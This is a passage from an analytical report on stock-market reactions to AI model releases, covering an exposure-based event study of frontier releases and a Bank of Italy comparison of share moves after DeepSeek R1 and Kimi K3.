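The researchers examined 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they class as frontier providers. From the day of a release to five trading days later, shares in the most exposed companies did better than those in the least exposed by an average of 1.7 per cent. About 0.4 points of that gap would probably have appeared without a release, because the most exposed companies also did better by 0.34 per cent in weeks with no frontier release. After the researchers adjusted for known patterns in share returns, such as the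 tendency of recent winners to keep rising, the gap shrank to 0.9 per cent and was only weakly significant. The 36 releases from other providers had a smaller effect.

Two of the 29 frontier releases took place in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 on the 5th and an update to Google's Gemini on the 19th. The list covers new models, so it does not include the plug-ins, which adapted an existing product. The 1.7 per cent figure does not cover 3 February, because that was two trading days before the release of Opus 4.6.

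Even the February releases on the list are hard to interpret. The period for Opus 4.6 runs to 12 February, so it includes Amazon's fall after it announced its spending plan and the market-wide fall on the 12th. The period for the Gemini update includes all three days of Gong's main window. Any single release also has little effect on an average of 29 releases. If the most exposed companies had done 5 points worse than the least exposed after Opus 4.6, that would have lowered the average by less than 0.2 points. The average could therefore be positive even if the most exposed companies did very badly in February.

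This measure of exposure also does not identify companies that build AI. Among S&P 500 companies, average exposure is highest for AppLovin, which helps phone app makers advertise and earn money, and lowest for the vaccine maker Moderna. The travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy are near the top, while AMD, which sells AI chips, is near the bottom. The average for high-technology companies is close to zero.

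A developer can have low exposure even if its business depends heavily on AI. When people use more AI, its shares may rise because customers are paying more or fall because the company has to build more data centres, and these effects can cancel out. The estimates are also noisy, since each one rests on 13 weekly observations, and a company can move from the top group to the bottom group between one release and the next. OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, and programmers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

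Borri and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang that defines a company's exposure differently, by how much of its employees' work AI could take over. After OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, shares in companies with high exposure rose about 5 per cent relative to those with low exposure. Investors seem to have expected AI to save the highly exposed companies money, whereas in February 2026 they were worried about companies whose products AI might replace. A legal publisher can be exposed in both ways, because AI may reduce its staff costs and also take its customers.

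### What investors learned from DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, compares two Chinese models released 18 months apart. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 per cent after each release, but different companies fell the most.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0 per cent | −4.6 per cent |
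| Microsoft | −2.1 per cent | −0.5 per cent |
| Alphabet | −4.2 per cent | −6.5 per cent |
| Amazon | +0.2 per cent | −3.0 per cent |
| Meta | +1.9 per cent | −5.2 per cent |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1 per cent |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1 per cent |

These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. The DeepSeek column covers one trading day and the Kimi column covers two. Taboga warns against treating the price changes as the effect of the models, because companies were also publishing quarterly results in both periods. In July, chip shares were falling generally and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

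DeepSeek R1 led investors to expect that AI would cost less to build and run. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek's reported training costs were also far below most estimates for American models. If good AI needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Meta and Amazon, which buy chips, had less to fear, and their shares rose slightly while the market fell. As with the legal plug-in, investors took a while to react. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and most of the selling came a week later, after the first user figures and technical analyses had appeared.

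Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was close to the best American models in capability but not especially cheap. A standard set of tests cost 29 per cent less to run on it than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than three times as much as on Zhipu's model. So investors had little reason to expect that AI would need fewer chips. They mainly learned that customers had another capable model to choose from at a similar price.

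Until then, Zhipu had offered the best freely downloadable model, and it had few other businesses to rely on. Alibaba and Tencent also build AI models but earn money in many other ways, and their shares fell by only 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. On cryptocurrency exchanges, futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic shares fell by 5.0 and 1.8 per cent, though thin trading may make those prices unreliable.

Going by the earlier example of a developer's value, DeepSeek R1 should have lowered developers' costs, while Kimi K3 should have reduced the share of the gains that each could keep. Investors had little reason to expect either effect from the legal plug-in. It showed what Anthropic intended to sell, but it ran on models that customers already had, did not make computing cheaper and did not add a new lab to the market.

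News of this kind should mainly hurt companies that sell software and information to businesses. Taboga's account of Kimi K3 helps to explain why. He argues that customers rarely buy a model alone, but instead buy a service that also includes connections to other programs, access to data, technical support and a company that takes legal responsibility. Firms that own these other parts can keep making money even when good models are easy to get. With the plug-ins, Anthropic began to supply some of these parts itself, which threatened companies that had less to fear from another capable model.

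Microsoft's and Alphabet's share prices give some support to the idea that investors were worried about Microsoft's office software in February and about competition between models in July. Of the four listed developers, Microsoft fell most on 3 February and least after Kimi K3's release in July, while Alphabet did the reverse. But this compares only four companies, and Microsoft's small recovery on 4 February fits the idea less well.

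The comparison gives no good reason for the plug-in to have hurt Amazon's or Meta's shares, since investors already knew that Anthropic was a strong competitor in AI models. Investors could have sold because they feared that keeping up with Anthropic would cost more, but the spending plans that Alphabet and Amazon announced over the next two days were much better evidence of that than the contract-review plug-in.

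An event study measures how investors' expectations changed, and those expectations may be wrong. After DeepSeek R1's release, people used far more AI, and chip purchases did not fall. Taboga estimates that weekly use through OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 were right that AI was becoming cheaper, but they misjudged how that would affect Nvidia's sales.
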